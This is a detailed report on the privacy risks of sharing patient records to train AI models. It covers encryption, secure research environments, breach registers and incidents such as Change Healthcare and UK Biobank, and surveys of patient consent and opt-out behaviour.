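With homomorphic encryption, a server can add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only someone with the key can read the answer. A hospital could let an outside company's server process Doyle's blood tests without revealing them to the company. Rahimian and colleagues cite the FAMHE system as evidence that several institutions can analyse data together in this way, but they warn that encrypted computation needs more computing power and technical skill than many organisations have. The encryption also protects data only during the calculation, so once the finished model is decrypted, it can leak as much patient information as any other model.

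Most homomorphic encryption schemes rely on a mathematical problem called Ring-LWE, and in November 2026 Anthropic published a faster way to solve some versions of it on a quantum computer. This doesn't put encrypted medical records in immediate danger. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the current US encryption standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. That estimate does not automatically apply to homomorphic encryption, because the attack's advantage over older methods grows with a setting called the ring degree. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gives degrees of 256 to 1,024 for the standards, while homomorphic encryption often uses 8,192 or more. Other settings also affect how many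 operations the attack needs, so the number has to be calculated for these schemes specifically.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson no longer considers Ring-LWE hard for quantum computers. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) agrees that the attack is impractical today, but notes that researchers often make such algorithms faster. This matters more for medical records than for most messages, because a thief could copy Doyle's encrypted diagnosis now and wait for a better attack. Hospitals could switch to encryption based on lattices without the special structure that the attack exploits. CIRG considers Anthropic's other results good evidence that this kind of encryption is secure, but it is less efficient, and encrypted computation is already slow.

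### Secure research environments and the Five Safes

A secure research environment brings the researcher to the records. In the UK, where people often call it a trusted research environment, its managers usually follow the Five Safes, a set of questions that staff at the Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: do the researchers have the training to use it properly, and can the managers trust them to follow the rules?
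- Safe settings: does the computer system prevent them from copying records or letting anyone else in?
- Safe data: have the managers removed details that the project doesn't need?
- Safe outputs: could anyone learn about a patient from the results?

No single safeguard has to be perfect. For instance, Doyle's record can keep its exact dates if the system stops anyone from removing it. This makes secure research environments well suited to outcome data.

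Output checkers handle the last question by inspecting every table and graph before it leaves. They look first for small numbers, since a table showing one woman aged 62 with lung cancer at a named clinic could identify her. They also compare tables. If one shows 47 patients with lung cancer in a district and another shows 46 after leaving out a single village, subtraction reveals that one patient lives in that village. OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing English general practice records, reduces both risks. It has researchers remove all counts of seven or fewer and round the rest to the nearest five, so both district totals would appear as 45.

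OpenSAFELY also keeps researchers away from the individual records. They write programs using invented data and submit them to the system, which runs them on the real records in the data centres where those records are already stored. OpenSAFELY publishes the programs and a log of what ran. In its first large study, in 2020, Williamson and colleagues linked the records of 17 million adults to 10,926 deaths from COVID-19 and measured how much age, sex and various illnesses affected the risk of dying from it. The results were tables of risks, which checkers know how to review.

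### Bringing a model to the records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model run inside a secure environment could find dangerous prescriptions. The environment held coded records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. A local committee approved the study after an assessment of its privacy risks and gave the researchers access for five months. They used gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, so they could run it where the records were held instead of sending the records to an AI company.

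An experienced clinician reviewed the model's advice on 277 patients, also inside the environment. The model flagged every patient who had a problem and correctly cleared 83% of those who did not. But it identified every problem and the right remedy in only 47% of patients, and it failed far more often because it misjudged a patient's circumstances than because it lacked medical facts. Tests on exam questions might have missed these failures, which is a good argument for letting researchers use real records.

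The environment also limited the study. It had no free-text notes, so neither the model nor the clinician could read why a doctor had chosen a drug. The researchers also could not use the coded records to decide whether the model or the clinician was right, because patients whose medication reviews had found a problem changed medicines within three months about as often as patients whose reviews had found none (30.8% and 30.2%). Even a very large collection of outcome data can lack the specific measure a researcher needs.

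Normand and colleagues published 45 short case descriptions to show how the model failed. Rules against releasing small counts don't help here, because each description concerns a single patient. A checker has to judge whether a relative or neighbour could recognise the patient, much as with de-identified notes.

### May a trained model leave?

Normand and colleagues could complete their study without taking a trained model out of the secure environment. Developers who train a diagnostic model in one usually want to use it in hospitals, but output checkers have no good way to approve its release. They can read a simple risk score with 20 coefficients almost like a table, but the largest Comet model has a billion parameters, none of which can be interpreted on its own. Some simpler models are worse because they contain actual patient records. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, makes predictions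 by looking up the most similar patients in its training data, so exporting the model means exporting the records of the patients it was trained on.

medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that large models should stay inside. The group, which campaigns for the confidentiality of NHS records, is particularly critical of Foresight, a model trained on the records of 57 million people in England. It wants researchers to test their models in the environment, work out what the models have found, and publish only that. Its example is the discovery that the drug dexamethasone helps some COVID-19 patients, which anyone can examine and challenge. A large model, on the other hand, may contain patient data "in a way no one can check".

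This rule works well for research that aims to explain something. It works less well for diagnosis, because nobody can reduce a model that finds early cancer in radiographs to a sentence that a radiologist could follow. If that model cannot leave the environment, hospitals would have to send each new patient's radiograph in and wait for the result. The environment would then become part of everyday care, with many more users and connections to protect. Patients would still face some risk from people who query the model.

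Environment staff can check a model's privacy before release by attacking it themselves. They are unusually well placed to do this because they have the training records and know who was left out. They can also read the training program and confirm that it used DP-SGD correctly, which an outsider has to take on trust. But an attack test covers only the attacks they try and can miss the few patients most at risk, and DP-SGD usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

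Staff could combine these checks with limits on who gets the model. They might release a small model with a strong privacy guarantee to anyone, and a larger one only to hospitals that agree not to copy it or let outsiders query it. They would still have to decide how much leakage is acceptable, and models have no accepted equivalent of the rule about counts of seven or fewer. The same problem will arise in the European Health Data Space.

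### Volunteers and unseen leaks

The hospitals in these studies chose to take part, and most had staff who could convert records into a common format and run the software. A small rural hospital may have no such staff. It would probably gain the most from other hospitals' data, but its patients are the least likely to be in these studies. Comet also excluded children and adults without two face-to-face visits within two years, so its results provide little evidence about people who rarely see a doctor. Randomly assigning hospitals to pool their records, federate them or work alone would separate the effects of each arrangement from those of the hospitals that choose it, but nobody has done this.

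Leaks from these systems may also go unnoticed. A coordinator can reconstruct patient data from the federated updates that hospitals already send, so the hospitals would see nothing unusual. Someone who searches a downloaded copy of MIMIC for a neighbour leaves no trace at the Boston hospital. A secure research environment can log every command, so its staff are much more likely to catch a researcher who searches for a neighbour there. The best-monitored system could therefore look the most dangerous when systems are compared by their number of reported incidents.

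## Incident records: hacking, misuse and mistaken disclosure

US law requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to report breaches of identifiable patient records to HHS, which lists every breach affecting 500 or more people on a public website. Registers like this show how patients' data gets out. Hackers cause nearly all of the large breaches, while curious or careless staff cause most of the small ones.

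### What the US register shows

Organisations reported 772 large breaches in 2025, the most in any year, affecting 139.7 million people, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Largest Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025* (2026). The number of people affected will probably rise, because first reports are often far too low. Conduent, which does back-office work for health organisations and government agencies, reported in October 2025 that its breach had affected 42,616 people, and by mid-2026 it had raised the number to 62.2 million.

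The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* has the fullest breakdown by cause, for breaches that happened in 2024.

| Cause | Large breaches | People affected | Small breaches (under 500 people) | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking or IT incident | 534 | 241,582,022 | 885 | 76,693 |
| Unauthorised access or disclosure | 108 | 1,256,501 | 69,773 | 196,567 |
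| Theft of devices or paper | 16 | 54,500 | 822 | 49,991 |
| Improper disposal | 3 | 9,809 | 226 | 6,150 |
| Loss | 2 | 5,224 | 2,593 | 11,217 |

These figures count a person once per breach, so 242.9 million is not the number of different people affected. The pattern was similar in the first half of 2025, when hacking accounted for 78% of large breaches and 97% of the people affected, according to HIPAA Guide's *Biggest Healthcare Data Breaches in H1 2025*. MIT News cited a much lower count, 747 breaches in 24 months, probably because the register's front page shows only cases still under investigation.

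Hackers seem to take most records from somewhere other than the medical record system doctors use. In 2024, large breaches affected 238 million people through network servers and fewer than 200,000 through electronic medical record systems. An organisation can name only one location for each breach, so the split between the two is rough. In 2025, hackers took the names and record numbers of 5.6 million people from Yale New Haven Health without getting into its medical record system.

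The small breaches affected fewer than five people each on average. In many of them, staff sent a letter or test result to the wrong patient. In others, staff looked up the records of co-workers, relatives and friends.

### Change Healthcare

The largest breach in the register happened at Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims and payments for US hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress in May 2024 that criminals had used stolen login details to enter a remote-work portal on 12 February. The portal didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The criminals moved through the company's systems, copied data and, nine days after entering, released ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them.

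UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million, but a second group soon claimed to have the data and demanded more money. The company had disconnected its systems to contain the attack, so for weeks many pharmacies could not check patients' insurance and hospitals could not send claims. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 74% reported direct effects on patient care. UnitedHealth estimated that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024.

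The attack on Change Healthcare affected 192.7 million people, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026). That final count came in October 2025, twenty months after the attack. Many of these people had probably never heard of Change, because it worked for their hospitals and insurers. Contractors reported 16% of the large breaches in 2024, but those breaches accounted for 85% of the people affected. Without Change, the contractors' share of people affected would have been about 29%, still higher than their share of the breaches.

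### Extortion with patients' own records

Criminals can also demand money from the patients. In late 2018 a hacker copied the patient database of Vastaamo, a Finnish company that ran psychotherapy centres. The database held therapists' notes on about 33,000 people. In autumn 2020 the hacker demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth about €450,000, from the company and began publishing patients' notes online. Patients then received emails demanding €200 each, rising to €500 if they did not pay within a day. In 2024 a Finnish district court sentenced the man it held responsible to six years and three months in prison.

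In the US, extortionists usually put pressure on the organisation instead. In early 2025, a group called Medusa stole the data of 1.3 million patients from SimonMed Imaging, a chain of radiology centres, and demanded $1 million not to leak or sell it. Kettering Health, a hospital group in Ohio, refused to pay another group that year, and the thieves published the stolen data, which covered 1.7 million people. If Doyle's hospital faced such a demand, she would have no say in whether it paid, but her diagnosis could end up online.

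### Staff who upload records to AI tools

In several incidents disclosed in 2026, staff themselves shared the records. On 5 November, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York announced that people had entered patients' information into AI tools for radiology research, without the patients' permission and against its policies. The data included medical record numbers, the numbers that identify each scan, dates of care, doctors' names, diagnoses and treatment plans, but not patients' names or addresses, according to *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026).

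The uploads took place from 10 to 20 June, according to a Taiwanese summary of US reports (葉, 2026, *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*). Weill Cornell says it first learned of them on 6 September, eleven weeks after they ended. It announced them 60 days after that, the longest delay HIPAA allows for telling patients. It found no sign of misuse, suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training.

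An outsider would struggle to identify anyone from these data, since a record number means little without the hospital's files. The hospital could probably have shared much the same information legally, as a limited data set, if the researchers had removed the record and scan numbers and the recipient had signed the required agreement.

The Johns Hopkins incident exposed patients more directly. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore alerted 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded their data to an AI tool the hospital had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). The file was a spreadsheet of admissions and treatment from May to September, with names, record numbers, dates, departments and medications. According to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), an internal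 review discovered the upload. The hospital told the employee to delete the file and the conversation, and asked the AI company to delete its copy.

It also offered credit monitoring, which warns people if someone tries to borrow money in their name. This doesn't fit the risk well, because the spreadsheet had no social security numbers or financial details. Patients have more reason to worry that someone will learn which department treated them and what drugs they take.

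Mistaken disclosures can happen even in studies approved by an ethics board. On 25 May 2026, during one such study, someone at Loma Linda University Health in California accidentally uploaded a file to an outside AI platform. The file may have included record numbers, birth dates and details of orthopaedic care, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool*.

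Many more uploads probably go unreported. 葉 cites a survey by The HIPAA Journal in which 40% of hospital staff said they had noticed colleagues using unauthorised AI tools, and 20% admitted using them. Not all of these users will have entered patients' details, but hospitals have disclosed only a handful of cases.

### UK Biobank's data on a marketplace

UK Biobank is a research database with health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, linked to their hospital records. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. The official review, UK Biobank (2026), describes more than 160 listings. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. One advertised tables covering all 500,000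 people, including diagnosis codes.

Hospitals in China traced two of the three listings to people who were not registered to use the data and had logged in through a colleague's account. Since 2024, UK Biobank had required most researchers to work on its own secure platform. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers export their results, and nobody checked whether those results contained patient records. UK Biobank believes that the sellers altered the tables and exported them as results. Other secure research environments use output checks designed to catch this kind of export.

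Alibaba removed the listings. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, although a contractor it had hired obtained an extract from one listing. UK Biobank banned the hospitals involved and closed the platform to all researchers until it could check outputs. Checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it planned an automated system for early 2027. By 22 May, 158 of about 425,000 contactable participants had withdrawn.

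The data had no names or addresses, but according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, the technology minister told Parliament that they could include sex, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status and lifestyle habits. The review's covering letter describes the data as free of "indirectly identifiable information" as well, which is hard to accept because a month of birth combined with a few diagnoses can be unique to one person.

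Researchers had also leaked UK Biobank data by accident. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a Guardian investigation in March 2026 found the data online on dozens of occasions, and one file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers had uploaded the data along with it.

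Closing the platform could not recover copies that had already been downloaded. Before August 2024, about 1,500 institutions could download the data, and about 700 of them have not confirmed that they deleted their copies when their projects ended.

### What a training project adds

Breach registers do not record whether a stolen file was meant for training a model, so nobody can use them to calculate how much risk sharing data for training adds. That risk could grow with the number of copies. If each organisation holding a copy of a dataset has an independent 1% chance of a breach each year, the chance of a leak that year is 1% with one copy and 18% with 20 copies (1 − 0.99²⁰). Over five years, the chance with 20 copies reaches 63%.

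If ten hospitals have 100,000 patients each, and each hospital has the same 1% chance of a breach in a year, an average of 10,000 patients are exposed a year. Copying all the records into one database with the same 1% chance adds another 10,000 to the average, because the hospitals still hold the originals. That added exposure would come as a rare loss of a million records at once. A database that large may also attract more attackers. De-identifying the pooled copy should reduce the added harm per patient.

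Every vendor in a project can bring in subcontractors. TriZetto, which handles billing for health organisations, was a subcontractor of OCHIN, a supplier of patient record software. Hackers broke into TriZetto and exposed the data of about 700,000 patients of clinics that use OCHIN. The HIPAA Journal has counted 44 organisations affected by the breach. Data on old systems is also vulnerable. According to UMC Health System's *Notice of Oracle Health / Cerner Incident* (2026), an intruder obtained data from outdated systems at its record vendor, Cerner, in or before January 2025. An intruder could likewise take a training file that a developer forgot to delete.

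A trained model may count as another copy of the records used to train it. UK Biobank sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on its participants' records to reproduce those records.

Attackers also have better tools than they did a year ago. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was much better than earlier ones at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Hospitals are vulnerable because they often run old software for years, and HHS investigators found that many organisations overlook such systems when they assess their risks. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, plans guides on defending against these models and using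 them for defence (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*).

However, the Change attackers got in with login details and a portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, and didn't need an advanced AI model. HHS investigators often found that organisations added multi-factor authentication only after a breach. The security rules HHS proposed in 2025 would require it. The register has no category for attacks that use AI, so if these increase, they will appear only as more hacking.

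### Why the registers contain no re-identifications

Researchers have repeatedly put names to de-identified records, but re-identification is not among the five causes the US register lists. Re-identification may be rare outside research, or it may happen without anyone noticing or having to report it.

The reporting rules alone could explain much of the gap. They cover only identifiable records, so if someone steals a de-identified copy of Doyle's file from a developer, HIPAA does not require a report, even if the thief later identifies her. An organisation that loses identifiable records can also avoid reporting by showing a low probability that anyone compromised the information. It must consider, among other factors, how likely re-identification is. The register would therefore contain few re-identifications even if they were common.

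Detection is also weak. UK Biobank knows of no participant re-identified without their cooperation in 14 years, which it expresses as a rate of less than 1 in 500,000. But that rate leaves out any case that went unnoticed. UK Biobank was already monitoring the internet for leaks, yet it learned of the Xianyu listings from a tip-off. If it can miss public advertisements for its data, it is unlikely to notice someone privately looking up a neighbour.

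The one known match involved a volunteer who gave a Guardian reporter personal health details, which the reporter used to find the volunteer's record. medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* treats this as proof that volunteers can be identified. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, said in response to the Guardian's reporting that there was no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified". Both statements can be true, because a single match shows that re-identification is possible but doesn't show how often it happens.

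Even misuse of named records can continue for years. Michigan Medicine told patients that, between October 2023 and November 2025, outsiders had fraudulently obtained records through a health data exchange network. When organisations report a breach, they often leave out how it happened. The cause was unknown in 34% of breaches across all industries in the first half of 2026, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026).

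There is better evidence that re-identification is rare among criminals who want money. They can steal millions of named records, so they have little reason to re-identify records without names. Blackmailers also have to contact their victims, as happened at Vastaamo, so if criminals were regularly blackmailing people with re-identified research data, some victims would probably have gone to the police or the press.

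This argument does not apply to an employer, an insurer or an acquaintance who only wants to learn about someone's health. The small breaches show that people look up others they know when they can, even in hospital systems that log who opens each record, and a downloaded research file has no such log.

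## What patients say about sharing, and what they do when given a choice

Even if nobody steals Margaret Doyle's record or works out whose it is, she may care who uses it and why. Her hospital can ask her first, share the record unless she objects, or share it without giving her a choice. Many patients say in surveys that they want to be asked and that they distrust companies, but few opt out when they can.

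### Five ways to handle one request

Suppose a company asks Doyle's hospital for her March radiograph and her November diagnosis, to train a model that detects early lung cancer.

Under specific consent, the hospital writes to Doyle, names the company, describes the model and sends her record only if she agrees. This lets her judge a real proposal. But a project with 100,000 patients needs 100,000 answers, and patients who have died of lung cancer, whose outcomes are essential for training the model, cannot answer. One project can also lead to others. In the Dutch project that Maris and colleagues studied, researchers are building a model to work out which kidney injuries a drug caused, and they want to use the resulting dataset to train later models that predict such injuries. Strictly, each later model would need a new round of letters.

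Under broad consent, the hospital asks Doyle once. She signs a form that allows future medical research, and a committee later decides whether the company's project qualifies. The hospital can then reuse her record for years, but she agreed before the company's plan existed. Meeder and Doerr doubt that agreeing to unspecified uses forever, with few restrictions, does much for a patient's autonomy.

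General consent can also fail when data go to a recipient nobody expected. Crisis Text Line, a US non-profit that counsels people in crisis by text message, gave users a link to terms of service that covered sharing anonymised data with researchers. It later licensed the data to its own for-profit subsidiary, Loris.ai, to train AI for customer service. Politico reported this in January 2022, and the non-profit ended the arrangement three days later, after a public outcry. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) suggests that the non-profit's main mistake was to promise never to share data with commercial organisations and then change its policy. Signing a consent form is a stronger agreement than clicking past terms of service, but a broad form can also leave unclear who will receive the data.

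Under dynamic consent, Doyle has an online account where she can accept or refuse the company's request, change her mind later, and look up who has used her record. This suits people who want different rules for different recipients. But patients who are ill, busy or offline may never answer, and the hospital then has to decide whether to share their records. If Doyle withdraws after the company has trained its model, the company cannot easily remove what the model learned from her radiograph.

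Under an opt-out, the hospital announces the project and shares Doyle's record unless she objects. Most patients do nothing, so the company gets a nearly complete set of records, and anyone with a strong objection can still refuse. The ethical case for an opt-out depends on patients hearing the announcement, because if Doyle never heard about the project, nobody can infer her wishes from her silence.

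Finally, an ethics board can waive consent under the legal conditions described earlier, and Doyle may never hear about the project. A waiver is often the only practical way to include patients who have died or moved away, and it avoids losing particular groups from the data. But it leaves Doyle unable to refuse. Consulting the affected communities, as Meeder and Doerr propose, could show what most former smokers accept, but Doyle might disagree.

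Patients are divided on how often researchers should ask before sharing their data. Howe, Chadwick and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public*, surveyed 1,684 people in 2019 and 2020, nearly all of them members of two long-running British health studies. About 42% wanted to be asked every time, 39% wanted to be asked once, and 5% did not want to be asked. Only 16% of the people invited replied, and all who did had agreed to take part in research before or had an interest in it.

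### Do patients owe their records to others?

Doyle's doctors choose her treatment based partly on what happened to earlier patients. Some people conclude that she owes her own record in return, because she has benefited from other people's data, sharing hers is only a small burden, and future patients would lose the same benefit if everyone refused. The 28 mostly older New Zealanders interviewed for *Contribution and legacy* described sharing as a way to give back to the health system and a sign of good character.

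People in the UK also cite free care as a reason to share their data. NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025) describes workshops in which 106 members of the public spent 18 hours discussing opt-outs. By the end, about a quarter saw a strong argument for allowing no opt-out, because people who use a free service have a "social contract" with it. Most (77%) would remove the opt-out when the NHS uses data to plan and improve services, but they wanted to keep it for research, where they worried more about who would use the data and who would profit.

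One reply is that Doyle has a duty, but the hospital has no right to enforce it. Many people think they ought to give blood, but nobody takes it without asking. Another is that she owes the duty to future patients, so it may not extend to a company that will sell the finished model back to her hospital. Sharing is also riskier for some people than for others. NHS England consulted 72 people from groups that researchers often miss, including transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse. Many feared that someone could use even de-identified, securely stored data against them, and they considered an opt-out essential.

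The argument from fairness gives most patients a good reason to leave their records in the training data, but it only weakly supports taking away their choice. The argument is strongest when the patients who supplied the data benefit from it, as they may in a public health service, and weaker when patients pay for their care and a company keeps the profit.

### Willingness depends on the recipient

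Many patients have little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of 2,039 US adults, in which 66% chose one of the two least trusting of four answers to a question about this. Knowing more about AI made no clear difference. People who had experienced discrimination in health care were less trusting, and those who trusted the health system in general were much more likely to trust it to use AI responsibly. The question was about using AI in care, so it does not show how many respondents would refuse to let a developer train on their records.

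People often respond more favourably when researchers ask about sharing data, at least with public bodies. Lewis, Groarke and colleagues (2025), in *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology*, asked 1,518 UK adults in November 2022 whether they supported the use of their "deidentified personal health data" to develop AI for cancer. Of these, 84% supported its use by public bodies such as universities, and 57% supported its use by private research companies.

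Other surveys find the same preference at very different levels. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,279 people about the NHS working with outside organisations. Two German surveys, *Sharing health data for research purposes* and *Health data sharing in Germany*, asked people who they would allow to use their own data.

| Survey | Universities or public research | Companies |
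|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues, UK | 84% | 57% (private research) |
| Understanding Patient Data, UK | 47% | 42% (drug companies), 35% (technology companies) |
| *Sharing health data for research purposes*, Germany | 91% | 30% (drug companies) |
| *Health data sharing in Germany* | 43% | 29% (private research) |

The German figures for public research differ by 48 points, far too much for a real difference of opinion to explain. The higher figure comes from a June 2022 telephone survey in which 1,308 people chose from a list of organisations that might receive anonymised data. The other survey let people say they were undecided. *The Impact of Trust and the Role of the Opt-Out Mechanism* warns that high approval rates often come from web surveys and from people who know little about data sharing, but the highest rate here came from a telephone survey. For a hospital, the order of these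 results is therefore more reliable than their size.

The preferred recipients also vary by country. In *Health data sharing in Germany*, 57% were willing to share with health insurers, more than with any other recipient, while 66% would refuse technology companies. In the telephone survey, support fell from 91% for German universities to 51% for universities worldwide, which is a problem for models that need patients from several countries. In the American survey in *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval*, the 982 respondents were about equally comfortable with an AI tool developed by hospitals (average score 2.45) and one developed by companies such as Google and IBM (2.34). That question was about who builds the tool, though, and people may care more about who holds their data.

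### De-identification, notice and payment

De-identifying data does not seem to make up for not asking patients for consent. Chandrasekaran, Takale and Moustakas (2025), in *Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, analysed survey answers that 6,904 Canadians gave in late 2023. About 65% were comfortable with scientists using their personal health data for AI research if they gave informed consent, but only 47% were comfortable if the data was de-identified and used without explicit consent. The two questions differed in both consent and de-identification, so the survey can't show how much de-identification alone reassured people.

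People also want to be told when their data is used, and many think they should be compensated. In *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, a survey of 199 people in the US, 64% were comfortable with developers using their medical information to build AI tools, 91% wanted notice and 83% thought they should be compensated. But being able to withdraw may persuade more patients to share than payment would. Of 90 breast cancer patients in *Acceptance, Perceived Usefulness, and Data Sharing in Mobile Health Apps*, 80% said that being able to withdraw at any time would make them likely to share data for research, and only 24% said the same of payment.

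A choice experiment tests such preferences less directly. People choose between two complete arrangements, and researchers work out from many choices how much each feature matters. In *Public preferences for health data sharing governance* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 1,481 Chinese adults made five choices each. The table shows how much each change to an arrangement raised or lowered the chance that people chose it.

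| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Routine data instead of sensitive data | +32 points |
| 50 yuan (about $7) instead of no reward | +14 points |
| Points for health services instead of no reward | +13 points |
| Right to withdraw and a yearly report on use, instead of a single notice | No clear effect |
| The same, plus confirmation before each use and regular audits | +8 points |
| A government-affiliated third party holds the data instead of a public hospital | +6 points |
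| Use for individual diagnosis and treatment instead of medical research | −10 points |

A yearly report made no measurable difference, but people valued having a say before each use combined with outside audits. Some of these average preferences reversed for sensitive data, which meant details such as genes, mental health and infectious disease. For such data, strong protection mattered more, people preferred a public hospital to the third party, and points for health services made them less willing to share. Offering patients rewards for psychiatric records might therefore discourage them from sharing.

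Participants in the experiment couldn't refuse both arrangements, and none of the recipients was a company, so the results don't show how many people would share their data or what would persuade them to share it with a developer. The participants were also unusually young and educated, with 91% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

### The reasons people give

Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues held eight online focus groups with 41 UK adults in 2024 and described three requests for health data to them (*Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, 2026). Participants were most comfortable with a university cancer project that needed limited data. They were less sure about a general research database that a patient hears about during a mental health appointment, and most cautious about a child's data going abroad with a company involved.

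Participants thought anonymisation was essential but did not expect it to be perfect. Several recognised that a rare illness or linked records could identify someone, and one worried that technology might undo today's anonymisation in ten years. The re-identification tests described earlier suggest these concerns are sensible. Participants also feared hacking, blackmail and discrimination by employers and insurers. One person with bipolar disorder said others had already used the diagnosis against them.

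Participants were suspicious of companies and expected them to put profit first, but also expected them to have the money to finish the work. One participant said, "I don't have concerns about companies making money as long as patients benefit." Several people shared data out of gratitude or a sense of duty, and others because there was too little research on their own condition.

Participants objected to being asked for consent at a distressing moment, and some wanted time at home to think. This makes timing a problem for outcome data, because the hospital first has the complete example it wants from Doyle on the day it tells her she has cancer. Participants trusted doctors more than researchers or company staff to ask for consent, but many doubted that doctors understood AI well enough to explain its risks.

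The groups probably under-represent people who distrust research. Kuo and colleagues recruited through social media and a registry of people who had agreed to hear about studies, and 73% of participants had a chronic condition.

### What patients in England did

People's choices in a survey have no consequences for them and may not match what they do, whereas England's opt-out figures record real decisions. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials* (Mehl, Morain and Sugarman, 2025) covers a related field, trials that take place within ordinary care. It found that 45 of 82 publications on ethics relied on hypothetical scenarios and only seven took place within a trial that was under way.

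The first large wave of objections followed care.data, a plan announced in 2013 to copy patients' general practice records into a national database and link them to hospital records. The NHS sent households a leaflet, which many people did not remember seeing. The NHS paused the plan in 2014 after doctors and privacy campaigners protested, and the government closed it in 2016. By then, more than a million patients had objected to having their data shared.

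The national data opt-out replaced the earlier system in May 2018. It stops the NHS from sharing a patient's confidential information for purposes beyond their own care, with some exceptions. It doesn't apply to anonymised data, so a developer could still train a model on an anonymised copy of Doyle's record after she opted out.

On 12 May 2021, the government announced a second plan for general practice records, General Practice Data for Planning and Research. The plan was to collect coded records from practices in a central, pseudonymised database, and patients had until 23 June to object. According to Computer Weekly's *Over a million opt out of NHS data-sharing*, 107,249 people registered a national opt-out in May and 1,275,153 did so in June, after newspapers and broadcasters picked up the story. The total number of opt-outs on 1 July was 3,032,917 (NHS Digital, 2021). The government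 postponed the plan and then dropped its start date.

*NHS national data opt outs* (Tazare, 2024) reports that the share of people who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97% in that month. It rose to 5.5% among women and 4.4% among men, and more than doubled among people in their forties, to 6.0%. Attitudes to privacy can hardly have changed so much in a few weeks, but more people had heard that they had a choice and that it might soon expire. NHS Digital thought that false social media posts might explain a smaller rise in autumn 2020.

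The surge in opt-outs did not reverse after the plan stalled, because people tend to leave their choice unchanged, whether they are in or out. *National data opt out*, an NHS page, put the opt-out rate at 5.40% in November 2024, and by May 2026 it was 5.62%.

Australia had a higher opt-out rate when it created an electronic health record, called My Health Record, for everyone who didn't refuse one. About 2.5 million people, or one in ten, had opted out by the January 2019 deadline, after months of argument about who could see the records. But they were refusing the record itself, including its use in their own care, so the figure doesn't directly measure objections to research.

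### Acceptance, ignorance or inconvenience?

About 94% of people in England have not opted out. Some of them clearly accept the use of their data. In the 2026 UK survey, 89% were comfortable with it, although 49% said it depended on the situation. Most people also did not opt out in June 2021, when news coverage included many reasons to do so.

Many others don't know they can opt out. In the same survey, 36% did not know and 21% were unsure. Inconvenience probably deters some of the rest. England has separate opt-outs for general practice records, other confidential information, and some individual programmes and studies. NHS England's participants found this overcomplicated and wanted one place to make the choice.

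In the survey, 27% of respondents believed they had already opted out, almost five times the official rate. Some may have been thinking of the separate opt-out at their general practice, and the survey covered the whole UK, but most were probably wrong. If so, perhaps one person in five believes they have opted out when the NHS is still using their data. This misunderstanding is a stronger objection to the current system than the low opt-out rate.

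The survey's findings about people who opt out are doubtful, because most of the respondents who said they had opted out probably had not. This group was more confident than average in the NHS's data security (64% against 52%) and more supportive of using patient data to develop digital tools (42% against 35%), which Understanding Patient Data takes as a sign of "informed caution". But some of them may have confused opting out with opting in, and fewer women than men said they had opted out, the reverse of the official figures.

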